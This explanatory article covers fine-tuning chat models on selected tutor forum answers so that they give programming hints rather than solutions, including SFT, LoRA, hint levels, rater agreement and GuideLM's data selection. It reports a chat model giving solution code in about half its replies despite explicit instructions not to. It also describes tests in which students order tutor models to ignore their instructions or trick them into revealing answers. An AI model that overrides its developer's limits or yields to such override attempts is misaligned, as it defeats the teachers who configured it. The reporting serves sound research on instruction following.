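# Fine-tuning a chat model on selected tutor answers so that it gives hints instead of solutions

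## Why chat models give solutions and how fine-tuning changes them

Fine-tuning on tutor answers adapts a general-purpose chat model to teaching. A chat model is a language model that its developer has already trained to answer users in conversation. Students who ask such a model for help with homework tend to get a solution, meaning help, in code or in words, that leaves them nothing to work out. To make the model give hints instead, teachers collect real student questions and good tutors' answers to them, keep the answers that guide without solving, and train the model further to imitate those answers. A hint moves the student forward but leaves the decisive step to the student.

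### One error, two replies

*dcc --help* (Taylor, Renzella and colleagues, 2023) uses the example of a small C program that declares an array of ten integers called `numbers`, fills elements 1 to 9 in a loop, and then prints element 0. C counts from 0, so the loop skips the first element and the program prints a variable that never received a value. GCC, a standard compiler, doesn't report the mistake, so the program runs and prints 0, and the novice sees nothing wrong. DCC, a compiler that the University of New South Wales built for beginners, stops the program and reports an uninitialised variable.

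OpenAI's model gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 then explained the report to the student. It correctly identified `numbers[0]` as the variable without a value and told the student to add the line `numbers[0] = 0;` before the print statement. Adding that line removes the message but doesn't correct the misunderstanding that caused the error, because the reply does not mention the loop, which starts at 1 where the student probably meant 0.

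A tutor sitting next to the student would more likely ask which elements the loop fills, and wait. The UNSW group later trained a model to respond more like this. *Towards Pedagogical LLMs with Supervised Fine Tuning for Computing Education* (Vassar, Renzella and colleagues, 2024) compares one of its replies with one from GPT-3.5, both about a program with six uninitialised variables. GPT-3.5 listed the variables and told the student to give them default values. The tuned model ended with a Socratic question, one meant to lead the student to the next step: "How might you make sure that every variable is initialized no matter what?" The student still learns what is wrong, but has to decide where to set the variables and what values to give them.

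### Where the habit of complete answers comes from

A language model trained only on internet text does not reliably answer its users. Developers turn it into an assistant through further training, which defines what counts as a good answer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes this process for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to reproduce them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked several outputs for the same prompt from best to worst, and the researchers trained a second model to predict those rankings. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the assistant to give replies that the second model scored highly.

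During training, the contractors had to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness. The written guidance for the final evaluations, which used a different order of priorities, explains helpfulness as following the user's intention and helping the user "solve their task". In borderline cases, raters were to choose the output they would rather receive from an assistant. This is sensible for someone who needs an email written, but a student who asks the model to make a program work has been assigned to find out why it doesn't. A contractor who reads only the message can't see that assignment. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their raters did not write the prompts and could misjudge what the user wanted.

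OpenAI's more recent *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how its models should behave, still explicitly says they should favour "an immediately usable artifact", such as runnable code, over a partial one that leaves work for the user. If a user pastes in code with test failures and no instruction, the document assumes the user is hoping for a fix. Jake Renzella, who co-wrote the DCC work, gave the educator's objection in a UNSW announcement in April 2024, saying that every industry except education wants AI to raise productivity.

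The same policy lets developers override these defaults. One of its examples is an algebra tutor whose developer has told the model not to give answers or full solutions. A student orders the model to ignore its instructions and solve a problem about the sides of a rectangular garden. In the reply that OpenAI marks as correct, the model offers to work through the problem together and asks how the student might turn the description into an equation. In principle, then, a single instruction should be enough to make the model act as a tutor.

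### What instructions achieved in DCC Help

The UNSW group tried this in a tool called DCC Help. After an error, a student types `dcc --help`, and the tool sends the model the source code, the compiler's message and the line number. If the error occurred while the program was running, the tool also sends the values of the variables at that moment. The prompt, which the student does not see, starts with a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's message) with instructions to act as a tutor and not to fix the program or provide code. It ends with a second reminder not to write code. In ten weeks, a cohort of 2,565 students used the tool more than 64,000 times. Nearly half of those uses were between six in the evening and eight in the morning, when teaching staff are mostly not around.

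Taylor and colleagues drew a random sample of 400 explanations, half for compile-time errors and half for run-time errors, and four reviewers with teaching experience judged 100 each. They found 90% of the compile-time explanations and 75% of the run-time ones conceptually accurate. But 48% of the compile-time and 49% of the run-time explanations contained code that gave the solution, despite two explicit instructions not to give it. The reviewers agreed more closely on whether an explanation contained such code than on any other item (a kappa of 0.73, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

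The 48% figure, which later work often cites, describes one model, gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, under one prompt in 2023. It counts only solutions given as code, not repairs spelled out in plain English, so the share of replies containing a solution in either form may have been higher. *Supervised Fine-Tuning LLMs to Behave as Pedagogical Agents in Programming Education* (Ross, Kansal and colleagues, 2025) takes the figure as a sign that prompting may not solve the problem, and as a reason for building GuideLM, the tuned successor in DCC Help. Results from one prompt are not enough to establish this. Taylor and colleagues themselves suggested trying better prompts or stripping code blocks out of the replies, though stripping would not remove solutions given in words.

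Taylor and colleagues write that it is unclear why the instructions failed. In the UNSW announcement, Alexandra Vassar attributed the failure to ChatGPT's design and hoped that a tuned model would reduce the share from about half to 10%. Her explanation is plausible given how the model was trained. A prompt changes the model's input but leaves its weights (the numbers inside the model that determine its output) as helpfulness training left them. A message made up of broken code and an error report looks just like the messages for which that training favoured a repair. However, nobody has isolated this cause in DCC Help.

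Views on the harm have also changed. In 2023 the group called the leaked code "not pedagogically harmful". The closest they came to offering evidence was a cursory look at a final exam taken without the tool, where students did not do significantly worse than in earlier terms. A year later Vassar and colleagues, including three of the group's four authors, listed giving solutions as a possible harm to learning, citing studies by others.

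Newer models are much better at withholding an answer. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) reports a test in which the system prompt tells the model not to reveal the answer to a maths question and the user tries to trick it into doing so. GPT-4o, from which Ross and colleagues made GuideLM, passed 33% of the time, GPT-4.5 77%, and the reasoning model o1 95%. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-5 Mini scored 96 to 97% on a similar test, and 99% after extra training on how to prioritise instructions.

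These scores do not transfer directly to DCC Help, where the two messages agreed and no student was pushing for the code, but the model gave it anyway. The maths test also checks only whether the answer stays hidden, so a model can pass with a reply that doesn't help the student. Still, the 2023 failure rate is not a reliable estimate of today's. The better a plain instruction works at preventing solutions, the more the case for tuning depends on the quality of the hints.

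### Supervised fine-tuning, step by step

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) repeats the first stage of the InstructGPT recipe, but it starts from a finished chat model and uses answers written by tutors instead of contractors. Each training pair consists of one student question and the tutor answer the model should imitate. Software splits both into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in the answer, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the token the tutor wrote more probable.

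The quantity that training reduces is the loss:

L = −Σ log p(answer token | question, earlier answer tokens)

The sum runs over the tokens of the answer. A token adds almost nothing if the model already gave it a probability near 1, and a lot if the model gave it a low probability. The "earlier answer tokens" are the tutor's, even where the model would have written something else. This is called teacher forcing. In use, the model continues from its own words instead, so a poor opening can lead it to write sentences unlike those in the tutor answers.

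The question serves as context but does not count towards the loss, which engineers call masking. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023), a study of open instruction datasets, multiplies each token's term in the loss by 1 if the token is in the answer and by 0 otherwise. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for masking: the model should learn to respond to questions, and training it to predict them wastes effort and can make it memorise prompts.

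*Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes including the question's tokens in the loss instead of masking them. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) gives questions and answers separate adjustable weights, which standard masking sets to 0 and 1. It argues that with the standard setting, the model may cope less well with unfamiliar prompts and may overfit to response patterns that recur in the data. Overfitting is a real worry for tutor answers, because a few hundred replies from a handful of tutors will repeat the same opening phrases.

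Suppose the tutor answered the array question with three tokens, "Check your loop", and there are only three candidates at each position. For the first position, the model gives "To" (as in "To fix this error") a probability of 0.80, "The" 0.15 and "Check" 0.05. It computes these probabilities from raw scores. One training step of size 1 down the slope of the loss raises the score of the tutor's token by one minus its probability, here 0.95. It lowers the score of each other token by that token's probability, here 0.80 for "To" and 0.15 for "The". Converting the new scores back into probabilities gives "Check" 0.21, "To" 0.58 and "The" 0.21. The same calculation gives the table's values for the other two positions.

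| Tutor's token | Probability before | Probability after | Loss before | Loss after | Main rival, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check | 0.05 | 0.21 | 2.996 | 1.564 | "To": 0.80, 0.58 |
| your | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.916 | 0.432 | "the": 0.50, 0.27 |
| loop | 0.10 | 0.32 | 2.303 | 1.125 | "code": 0.70, 0.46 |
| Whole answer | 0.002 | 0.044 | 6.215 | 3.121 | |

The probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the three, goes from 0.2% to 4.4%. The word that used to open a solution has lost ground. But "The" also rose, from 0.15 to 0.21, although the tutor did not write it. The step took most from the favourite, and part of what it took went to a word that could just as well begin "The fix is to add a line". SFT never shows the model a solution marked as bad. It only makes the tutor's words more likely, and solutions become rarer to the extent that those words crowd them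 out. (Preference training, which uses pairs of replies with one marked as better, does contain such a contrast.)

Real training changes the weights used to compute the scores, and it does so in much smaller steps than in the example, each usually averaged over several pairs. Because the model uses the same weights for every input, a change made for this question also shifts its replies to others. The model can therefore learn to give hints about programs no tutor ever saw, but it can also get worse at tasks the training pairs didn't cover.

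One pass through all the pairs is an epoch, and developers usually make several. Too many passes lead to overfitting, where the loss keeps falling on the training pairs but rises on pairs held back for checking. Ouyang and colleagues saw this after a single epoch but trained for 16, because human raters kept preferring the later versions. The loss measures how closely a tutor model predicts the tutors' wording, so somebody still has to read its replies to find out whether they help.

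Changing all the weights of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA) needs much less. In *LoRA*, Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) freeze each original weight matrix W₀ and train only a correction to it, the product of two thin matrices, B and A. The layer then computes with W₀ + BA. In GPT-3, such a matrix can measure 12,288 by 12,288, or about 151 million numbers. If B has two columns and A has two rows (rank 2), they contain only 49,152 numbers to train. B starts at zero, so before the first training step the adapted model is identical to the base model, the chat model before tuning.

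LoRA cut the number of trainable values for GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000, and in one set-up it shrank the stored file from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A university could keep one large model and a small adapter for each course. LoRA matched or beat full fine-tuning on the tasks that Hu and colleagues tried, which included language understanding, database queries and summaries of conversations, but not tutoring. Ross and colleagues mention LoRA as a common technique, but they tuned GuideLM through OpenAI's service and do not state which method the service used.

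### Why tutors withhold

Refusing a student the answer that they asked for needs a justification, and the UNSW group takes it from two theories of learning.

Constructivism holds that learners build knowledge by doing, and that being told is a poor substitute. Vassar and colleagues cite Mordechai Ben-Ari's 1998 account of how it applies to computer science. On this view, the pasted line `numbers[0] = 0;` gives the student a working program but no better understanding of how loops count.

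Cognitive load theory, which the group cites from the psychologist John Sweller, holds that working memory is very limited and that learning takes time and conscious effort. Under this theory, a tutor should be brief and spare the student effort that teaches nothing, such as deciphering a compiler message. It is harder to derive how much the tutor should withhold, because a novice who gets too little help also uses up effort searching for the answer.

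### The argument in five premises

The case for tuning on selected tutor answers depends on five premises, and each needs its own evidence. The first four could hold for a model that still leaves students no better off.

1. The kept answers are good help. Tutors on a course forum can be wrong, or curt, or give a solution with a question mark at the end. Much therefore depends on selection, the decision by stated criteria about which training pairs to keep.

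2. The model learns what made them good. The loss treats every token of an answer alike, whether it carries the hint, a greeting or a typing error. A model could pick up the length and tone of tutor replies without the judgement about what to leave out.

3. It stays correct. A tutor's short question about a loop is useful because the tutor has read the program and found the fault there. The tuned model has to find the fault too, and training on the wording of such questions does not guarantee that it will.

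4. It behaves so in new and longer conversations. Many students who receive a hint will write back and ask for the answer. A training set of single questions and answers has no example of what a good tutor does next.

5. Students so taught learn more. The test is what they can do later without the tool, compared with students who had an ordinary chat model, or no help at all.

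## What separates a hint from a solution

Keeping only the tutor answers that guide without solving requires judging each answer. A corrected program is clearly a solution and a pointer to the lecture on arrays clearly isn't, but most help falls between the two. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) classifies help from people and language models by how much of the solution it reveals. In the study's standard condition, full solutions made up 5% of the human interventions and 14% of the models'. Two intermediate categories, "strong narrowing or near-solution scaffold" and "key mechanism disclosure", together made up 57% of the human interventions and 76% of the models'.

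### Hints, questions, over-help and examples

If the loop in the earlier array program begins `for (int i = 1; i < 10; i++)`, "Start `i` at 0" is a solution, just as the corrected line of code would be. A hint leaves the student to notice that the loop misses an element, which is the decisive step.

A hint can be a Socratic question, such as "Which elements have a value when the loop ends?", or a statement, such as "C numbers array elements from 0". A question that contains the answer is not a hint.

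Over-help is help beyond what the student needs to continue alone, even if it stops short of a solution. Whether a reply over-helps depends on the student as well as the reply. "Your loop never reaches element 0" may be just enough for a student who has stared at the code for an hour, but too much for one who would have found the bug by printing the array. A rater who sees only the program and the reply has to guess which kind of student was asking.

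An illustrative example is code that shows how something works in a different program, such as a loop that sets a week's rainfall totals to zero. A rule against all code would exclude such examples, even though they don't fix the student's own program.

### Eight rungs of help

*Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer* (Pisan, 2026) divides help into eight levels, H0 to H7, for a tutoring system that limits the level of each reply. The replies in the table are made-up examples for the array program.

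| Rung | What the tutor does | Reply to the student with the array program |
|---|---|---|
| H0 | Acknowledges and encourages | "Thanks for posting the whole program. This error catches a lot of people." |
| H1 | Restates or clarifies the problem | "So the program compiles, but DCC stops it at the line that prints `numbers[0]`." |
| H2 | Points to a concept, slide or definition | "Have another look at the slide on how C numbers the elements of an array." |
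| H3 | Asks a leading question about the very next step | "Which elements have a value by the time your loop ends?" |
| H4 | Describes the approach in words, without code | "Make sure the loop has visited every element before you print one." |
| H5 | Works through an example on a different problem | "This loop clears a week of rainfall: `for (int day = 0; day < 7; day++) rain[day] = 0;` The seven days have the numbers 0 to 6." |
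| H6 | Gives pseudocode with the key lines left blank | "For each `i` from ___ to ___, give `numbers[i]` a value. Then print `numbers[0]`." |
| H7 | Shows the full, working solution | The whole corrected program, with the loop starting at `int i = 0`. |

Pisan allows no code up to H4 and progressively more from H5 on. This order works well for a long assignment, since an example on another problem is still far from a finished program. For a one-character bug, the upper levels are hard to tell apart, because the rainfall loop shows the `= 0` that the student needs and the first blank at H6 is the bug itself.

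Even H4 becomes a solution if the tutor describes the approach a little more exactly. Pisan found this when testing the system with scripted students. The tutor obeyed the ban on code but named the exact bug in prose, such as a `<=` that should have been `<`. Pisan counted this as giving the answer and rewrote the instructions for the low rungs. The tutor now has to point to the area of the bug and ask one leading question, without naming the bug, the wrong token or the fix.

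Questions on the same rung can also differ a lot in how much they reveal. In *Can Language Models Employ the Socratic Method?*, Al-Hossami, Bunescu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to write down Socratic advice for debugging. Ten people with teaching experience wrote 151 conversations with an imaginary novice whose program had a single bug. At each instructor turn, they tried to list every useful question they could think of.

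One of the programs should compute a factorial in Python but returns 0 for every positive number, because its loop multiplies by 0 on the first pass. The least revealing question is what happens, line by line, when n is 1. The most revealing is what `range(n)` does, which points the student directly to the faulty construct. Both are H3 questions. The team excluded any question that contained the fix, such as whether the student could replace `range(n)` with `range(1, n+1)`.

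### The definitions that raters have used

The three academics who evaluated GuideLM for Ross and colleagues were given vague criteria. "Overhelpful" was defined by the question "Is the response provided overhelpful?", so each rater had to decide how much help was too much. "Socratic Guidance" meant giving students "concepts to think about rather than providing solutions explicitly", so a reply could qualify without asking a question.

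The same group used a different standard to choose the training data. An answer was not over-helpful if it offered suggestions or encouragement "but not a complete code fix". Read literally, that wording allows "start `i` at 0", because the fix is given in words rather than code. A separate criterion allowed "demonstrative" code blocks, meaning illustrative examples, but no working correction of the student's program.

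Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing the Gap*, a later study from the same university, used three separate yes-or-no criteria:

- "No Solution": the reply does not directly give the full solution, in code or in prose.
- "No Overhelp": the reply avoids over-direction and leaves room for problem solving and critical thinking.
- "Socratic": the reply gives guidance on the error and includes "at least one relevant guiding question or statement".

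Lee Solano and colleagues credit Ross and colleagues for the last two, but only the earlier version of "Socratic" requires the tutor to withhold the solution. The reply "What happens if you start `i` at 0?" is a question that contains the answer. It can count as Socratic under the later wording while failing "No Solution", but it isn't Socratic under the earlier wording. The statement "C numbers array elements from 0" withholds the solution, asks nothing, and passes as Socratic under both. The two studies' "Socratic" scores therefore don't measure the same thing.

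Two other groups found that a single reply can both guide the student and give away the answer. In *Howzat?*, Brown, Weill-Tessier and colleagues (2024) labelled 100 hints for Java novices, written by models and by experienced teachers. A hint was "Telling" if it told the student exactly what to change, in code or in equivalent words, and "Guiding" if it gave specific feedback on the student's code beyond that instruction. Although all 100 were meant as hints, 24 were Telling, and 11 of those were also Guiding.

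*EduFair-Bench* (Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI tutors in school mathematics, physics and chemistry, keeps "answer leakage" and "scaffolding" as independent labels for the same reason. By asking for a calculation, a tutor can reveal the step that the student was supposed to find.

### Hard cases

Tutors often name the faulty line, which gives away more when finding that line is a larger part of the work. In the array program, DCC reports the error at the print statement, where the missing value shows up, so a tutor who points to the loop has done the search for the student. In a program of a few lines, the student then has little left to do.

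Teachers seem to accept hints that reveal more than Pisan's rule allows. In the study by Brown and colleagues, Java educators compared pairs of hints without knowing who or what had written them. One program was meant to check for palindromes, but its loop hardly ever ran. The highest-ranked hint quoted the faulty condition, `i == 0`, explained its effect and asked whether the student had intended it. The lowest-ranked hint gave the correct condition, `i >= 0`. A tutor on Pisan's low rungs could not have sent the highest-ranked hint, because it names the faulty token.

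"Have you tried setting `i` to 0?" is a solution phrased as a question. Brown and colleagues list almost the same advice, to start the loop at 0 instead of 1, as an example of telling. A quick check is to remove "have you tried" and see whether an instruction remains, but this misses subtler cases. Al-Hossami and colleagues marked down a question in which GPT-4 asked how the student could move the `return` statement so that the program processed the whole list. The question sounds open, but it reveals that the `return` is misplaced, which is what the student was supposed to find.

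A filter that searches for code doesn't catch pseudocode in plain words. "Go through the elements from number 0 to number 9, give each one a value, then print the first" has no braces or semicolons, and Pisan's automatic code detector lets such text pass by design. The student then only has to translate it into C. This reply is a fair hint for someone practising C syntax, since the translation may be the whole exercise, but it gives the solution to a student who miscounted the loop.

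A worked example on a twin problem can give away the answer if the two problems are too similar. *Exploring How Multiple Levels of GPT-Generated Programming Hints Support or Disappoint Novices* (2024) compares such examples with "bottom-out" hints, which contain the code the student needs. The example was enough about three quarters of the time, and otherwise novices went on to the bottom-out hint. One participant saw what was missing as soon as she compared her own code with the example. According to the study, making that comparison takes more thought than applying a bottom-out hint. The rainfall loop would require very little thought, since a student can copy the 0 without asking why it is there. A tutor could choose a less similar twin, such as a program that reads every letter of a word.

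Some questions deserve a direct answer. If a student asks what "uninitialised" means, working out the definition isn't part of the assignment, and replying "What do you think it means?" withholds it for no purpose. Zhao and colleagues count a tutor's reply as a leak only if it reveals what the student "is expected to reach independently". Pisan also had to allow direct answers, after a model that checked the tutor's replies flagged a general fact about the programming language because no course material supported it.

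A tutor model can also keep asking questions for too long. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which human tutors supervised Google's LearnLM. The tutors often stepped in when the model kept questioning a pupil who had lost patience. One tutor described it pressing a child to explain an answer the child had already got right.

A question can also be too vague to help. "Have you checked your loop carefully?" neither gives the solution nor helps too much, so a filter that only rejects prohibited content would keep it. Zhao and colleagues do not count such questions as scaffolding. They require that a question target a particular computation, concept or reasoning step, that the tutor not answer it in the same turn, and that the step bring the student closer to the solution.

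When a student can't answer a tutor's question, repeating it may help less than addressing the error. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (Ahtisham, Vanacore and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,260 chemistry sessions. After one of the tutor's scripted questions had failed, students recovered in 28% of cases if the tutor repeated it and in 40% if the tutor addressed the error instead. The tutor's choices weren't random, so the students who got the repeats may have been harder to help, and recovery means only that the next reply was correct.

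### How far experts agree

In the evaluation by Lee Solano and colleagues, four experienced teachers of introductory programming marked the same 20 student errors, with eight replies to each. To measure their agreement, the researchers used AC1, a coefficient devised by the statistician Kilem Gwet. Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, give the formula:

AC1 = (Pa − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

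Pa, the observed agreement, is the share of rater pairs that gave the same mark, averaged over all replies. Four raters form six pairs. All six pairs agree if the raters all give the same mark, three agree if the raters split three to one, and two agree if they split two to two. Pe is the agreement expected by chance. For a yes-or-no criterion it equals 2π(1 − π), where π is the overall share of "yes" marks, and it never exceeds 0.5. AC1 is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level. With four raters, the lowest possible value is −0.33, which occurs when they split two to two on every reply.

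Cohen's kappa, the more common measure, has the same form but a different chance term, which is the agreement expected if each rater assigned labels at random, at their usual rates. When nearly all items get the same label, this term is close to 1, and kappa can fall close to 0 even though the raters mostly agree. Zec and colleagues had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. The evaluators chose "individual" for 161 of their 171 labels. Kappa was 0.04 and AC1 was 0.88.

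The table gives the four teachers' AC1 values. The last two columns are estimates calculated from the formula, using the average share of "yes" marks over all 100 errors in the expert evaluation. That share may differ from the share in the 20 errors that all four teachers marked.

| Criterion | AC1 | Replies marked "yes" | Pairs of experts in agreement (estimate) | Agreement if they marked at random at that rate |
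|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.84 | 85% | 88% | 75% |
| No Overhelp | 0.72 | 85% | 79% | 75% |
| No Solution | 0.50 | 81% | 65% | 69% |
| Socratic | −0.12 | 57% | 43% | 51% |

The teachers clearly agreed on what counts as correct, but not on what counts as Socratic. When judging whether an answer was Socratic, two teachers gave the same mark less often than if they had marked at random.

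The values in between are harder to interpret. Lee Solano and colleagues call the 0.72 for "No Overhelp" "substantial", but that label comes from a scale for kappa. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying the scale to AC1. The estimates suggest that much of the agreement on "No Overhelp" and "No Solution" arose because most replies passed. With so few failures, the sample can't show whether the teachers would agree on which replies over-help.

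The AC1 of 0.50 for "No Solution" is surprisingly low, since this might seem the most objective of the three teaching criteria. Taylor and colleagues' reviewers had reached a kappa of 0.73 on whether a DCC Help explanation contained code that gave the solution. About half of the explanations did, and kappa and AC1 are close when labels are so evenly split, so the two figures are roughly comparable. The likely reason for the lower agreement is that the later criterion also covers solutions in prose. Deciding whether a sentence amounts to a repair involves all the hard cases above, so it is harder than seeing whether a block of code repairs the program. However, the raters and the replies were also different, which could have affected agreement too.

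The wording of the "Socratic" criterion probably caused disagreement among the teachers. Seven of the eight replies to each error came from a prompt that asked the model to end with hints and guidance. Nearly all of these should have contained a "guiding question or statement", yet the teachers accepted only 57% of the replies. Some teachers must have wanted more than the definition required, perhaps an actual question. If two teachers accept statements and two insist on questions, the marks repeatedly split two to two, and AC1 turns negative. Lee Solano and colleagues caution that the criterion may need refinement.

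Tutors' intentions are also hard to read from their words. For *MathDial* (2023), a collection of maths tutoring conversations, teachers labelled each of their own messages with the kind of move it made. Two outsiders then labelled 102 of them. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.60 with each other but only 0.49 and 0.34 with the teachers.

Training annotators improves their agreement a good deal. Trained annotators in *Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (2024) averaged a kappa of 0.71 over eight qualities of a tutor's reply. In *Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026), a study of AI tutors in cybersecurity, two coders sorted replies into five categories, from probing to solution, and reached 0.83 after three rounds of 50. Zhao and colleagues held four workshops and wrote step-by-step decision rules. Their three annotators then reached a Krippendorff's alpha (another coefficient on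 which 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.93 for leakage and 0.81 for scaffolding. They apparently measured this on the same 180 turns they had used to refine the rules, which would inflate the result. Such figures also show only that people can apply the same rules, and another team could write different rules for "Socratic" and agree just as well.

Brown and colleagues asked educators which of two hints was better, without giving them a definition of a good hint. The resulting rankings had reliabilities of 0.60 to 0.76, where 0.7 usually counts as sufficient, so teachers can agree fairly well on which hint they prefer.

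### Selecting data and claiming gains on a disputed label

Disagreement between raters is most harmful when selecting training pairs, because one person's mark may decide whether a pair is kept. By the estimate above, a second expert would have marked 57% of the replies differently for "Socratic". A data set chosen by that label would depend heavily on who applied it, and the model would learn that person's reading of the word. Two people should therefore judge at least a sample of the pairs independently, under written rules, before anyone filters the rest. The rules also need to cover what a reply must contain, such as a specific next step for the student, or the vague questions will pass.

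Disagreement between experts matters less when comparing models, provided the same expert marks every model's reply to a given error, as in both UNSW evaluations, because a strict expert then lowers all the scores alike. The 8% gain in "Socratic guidance" that Ross and colleagues report for GuideLM and its smaller version may well be real, but it is unclear what improved. The replies might contain more questions, fewer stated fixes, or more talk of concepts. The three raters in that study calibrated together on twelve replies and then divided up the rest, so there is no figure for how often they would have disagreed.

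The claim that a model gives hints instead of solutions would be easier to check if evaluators reported separately whether each reply asks the student something, states the change to make, and leaves the student with a definite next step to try.

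## Where the tutor answers come from and which are kept

To train GuideLM, Ross and colleagues at UNSW used answers that tutors had already written on the university's course forum. They started with about 129,000 question-and-answer pairs and kept 528. They removed most of the others before anyone had judged whether the answers were good teaching.

### From 129,000 forum pairs to 528

Trained teaching assistants answer students' questions on the forum, which fifteen courses had used, as part of their paid work. The team had the university's ethics approval and let lecturers withdraw their courses, and ten of the fifteen were withdrawn. The published account does not mention offering the same choice to the students and tutors who had written the posts. The other five courses supplied the 129,000 pairs, which the team narrowed to about 13,000 from introductory programming, the subject that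 DCC Help serves.

A Python script then removed email addresses, student ID numbers, web addresses, the names of students and tutors, and the question templates that courses give students. It also discarded pairs with a question under nine characters or an answer under two. These limits remove little more than blank posts, since even the answer "No" is long enough. The script deleted line breaks as well, which can damage C code because a `//` comment runs to the end of its line. Without line breaks, all the code after the `//` becomes part of the comment.

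Next, five senior teaching assistants each judged 500 pairs, picked at random from the 13,000. They marked a pair "Yes" if it met all eight of the team's criteria, "No" if it failed any of them, and "N/A" if it wasn't about programming, for example if it was about a deadline. They marked 528 of the 2,500 pairs (21%) "Yes", 53% "No" and 25% "N/A". So the senior assistants kept only about 28% of the answers to programming questions, although trained, paid tutors had written all of them.

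Nobody judged the remaining 10,500 introductory pairs. At the same rate, about 2,200 of them would have been kept. Reading them all would have taken an assistant 175 hours at one minute a pair. The price of training was not the obstacle, since Ross and colleagues put the cost of developing both GuideLM models at US$250, which can hardly include the assistants' pay.

### The eight criteria

The table lists the criteria, with made-up answers to the student whose loop skips element 0 of the array.

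| Criterion | Failure it guards against | Answer that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and helpful | A mistake, which the model would learn as readily as a right answer | "C arrays start at 1, so your loop is fine." |
| Self-contained: complete and definitive, with no reference to other sources | A reply that makes sense only next to a slide or an earlier post | "See what I wrote two posts up." |
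| Not over-helpful: suggestions or encouragement, but no complete code fix | A finished repair | "Replace your loop with `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)`." |
| Formal in tone and not dismissive | Slang and impatience | "lol just read the error" |
| Code only as a demonstration | A corrected version of the student's own program | The whole program, pasted back with one character changed |
| Nothing that identifies a person | Personal details that the script missed and the model might repeat | "Your lab partner on Tuesday had the same bug." |
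| No assessment details | Advice tied to one term's assignments or marking | "The Lab 3 autotest only checks the last line." |
| About the C language, common bugs and style | Administration and small talk | "The deadline is Friday." |

Some of these requirements are hard to satisfy together. A complete and definitive answer to "Why does my program print 0?" would say that the loop starts at 1, which would give away the decisive step. The published criteria don't resolve this conflict, so each assistant had to decide alone how to handle it.

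Requiring answers to be self-contained, with no reference to other sources, also removes some good tutoring. It excludes answers that point to a lecture slide, which is a standard hint (H2 on Pisan's scale). It also excludes questions such as "Could you post the rest of the loop?", so the fine-tuning data has no examples of a tutor asking for missing information.

None of the eight criteria requires a question or a next step for the student to try. A plain definition of "uninitialised" meets all of them. The selection therefore favours correct, polite explanations that don't include the corrected code. This is a sensible standard for a forum, but it is looser than "guides without solving", and Ross and colleagues don't report how many of the 528 answers contain a question for the student.

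Suppose a tutor had answered the array question like this:

> hey Priya, same thing Tom had in the Tuesday lab lol. arrays start at 0 so ur loop misses one. use `for (int i = 0; i < 10; i++)` and ull pass the lab 3 autotest. week 3 slides if still stuck

The script would delete the two names. The rest is correct, helpful and about C, so it passes two criteria. It isn't self-contained, because it relies on the slides and on a conversation in the lab. The corrected loop is over-helpful and goes beyond a demonstration. The tone is too casual, the autotest is an assessment detail, and classmates might still identify Tom from "the Tuesday lab". Any one of these failures is enough for a "No", so the useful remark that the loop misses an element is discarded too.

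A version that should pass keeps that remark's purpose but lets the student discover it:

> An array element has no value until your program stores one in it. After `int marks[3]; marks[1] = 5;`, for example, only `marks[1]` has a value. C numbers array elements from 0. You could write down every value `i` takes in your loop. Is the number of the element you print among them?

A strict assistant might still object that this answer isn't "definitive", since it never states what is wrong with the loop. The UNSW assistants could only keep or reject a pair, not rewrite it, so an answer with one bad sentence was discarded just like a useless one.

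### What one judgement per pair leaves unknown

Neither of the project's two reports shows that a second person judged any of the pairs, so the influence of individual assistants on the 528 is unknown. A rough calculation shows how large it could be. Assume a second assistant who keeps the same overall share of pairs, p = 0.21, and whose agreement with the first has a kappa of κ. The second assistant would then reject this share of the pairs that the first had kept:

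(1 − κ)(1 − p)

Taylor and colleagues' reviewers reached a kappa of 0.73 when checking for solution code. If the two assistants agreed equally well, the second would reject about 113 of the 528 pairs the first had kept (21%) and keep the same number that the first had rejected. At a kappa of 0.5, the second would reject about 209. Judging a pair on all eight criteria is harder than spotting code, although the administrative questions are easy to agree on.

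The totals also don't show how many pairs each of the five assistants kept. The average was about 106, but a lenient assistant could have kept 200 and a strict one 40, and the model would then have learned much more from the lenient one's choices. Ross and colleagues don't break down the rejections by criterion either. If most of the rejected answers gave away solutions, ordinary forum tutors are poor models for a hint-giving tutor, but the tutoring may have been fine if most were rejected only for mentioning a lab exercise.

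### Two accounts of the same selection

Vassar and colleagues described the project in 2024 with the same figures, 528 pairs and 21%, but their account differs from the 2025 one in three ways.

They present the 2,500 pairs as the whole data set, taken from five terms of programming forums, and do not mention the 13,000. They also call these pairs "high quality", although 79% failed the selection. The 2025 account describes the 2,500 as a random sample from a larger pool.

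The base model in 2024 was GPT-3.5, while the two GuideLM models of 2025 started from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A result for one model may therefore not hold for another, even though the training pairs were apparently the same.

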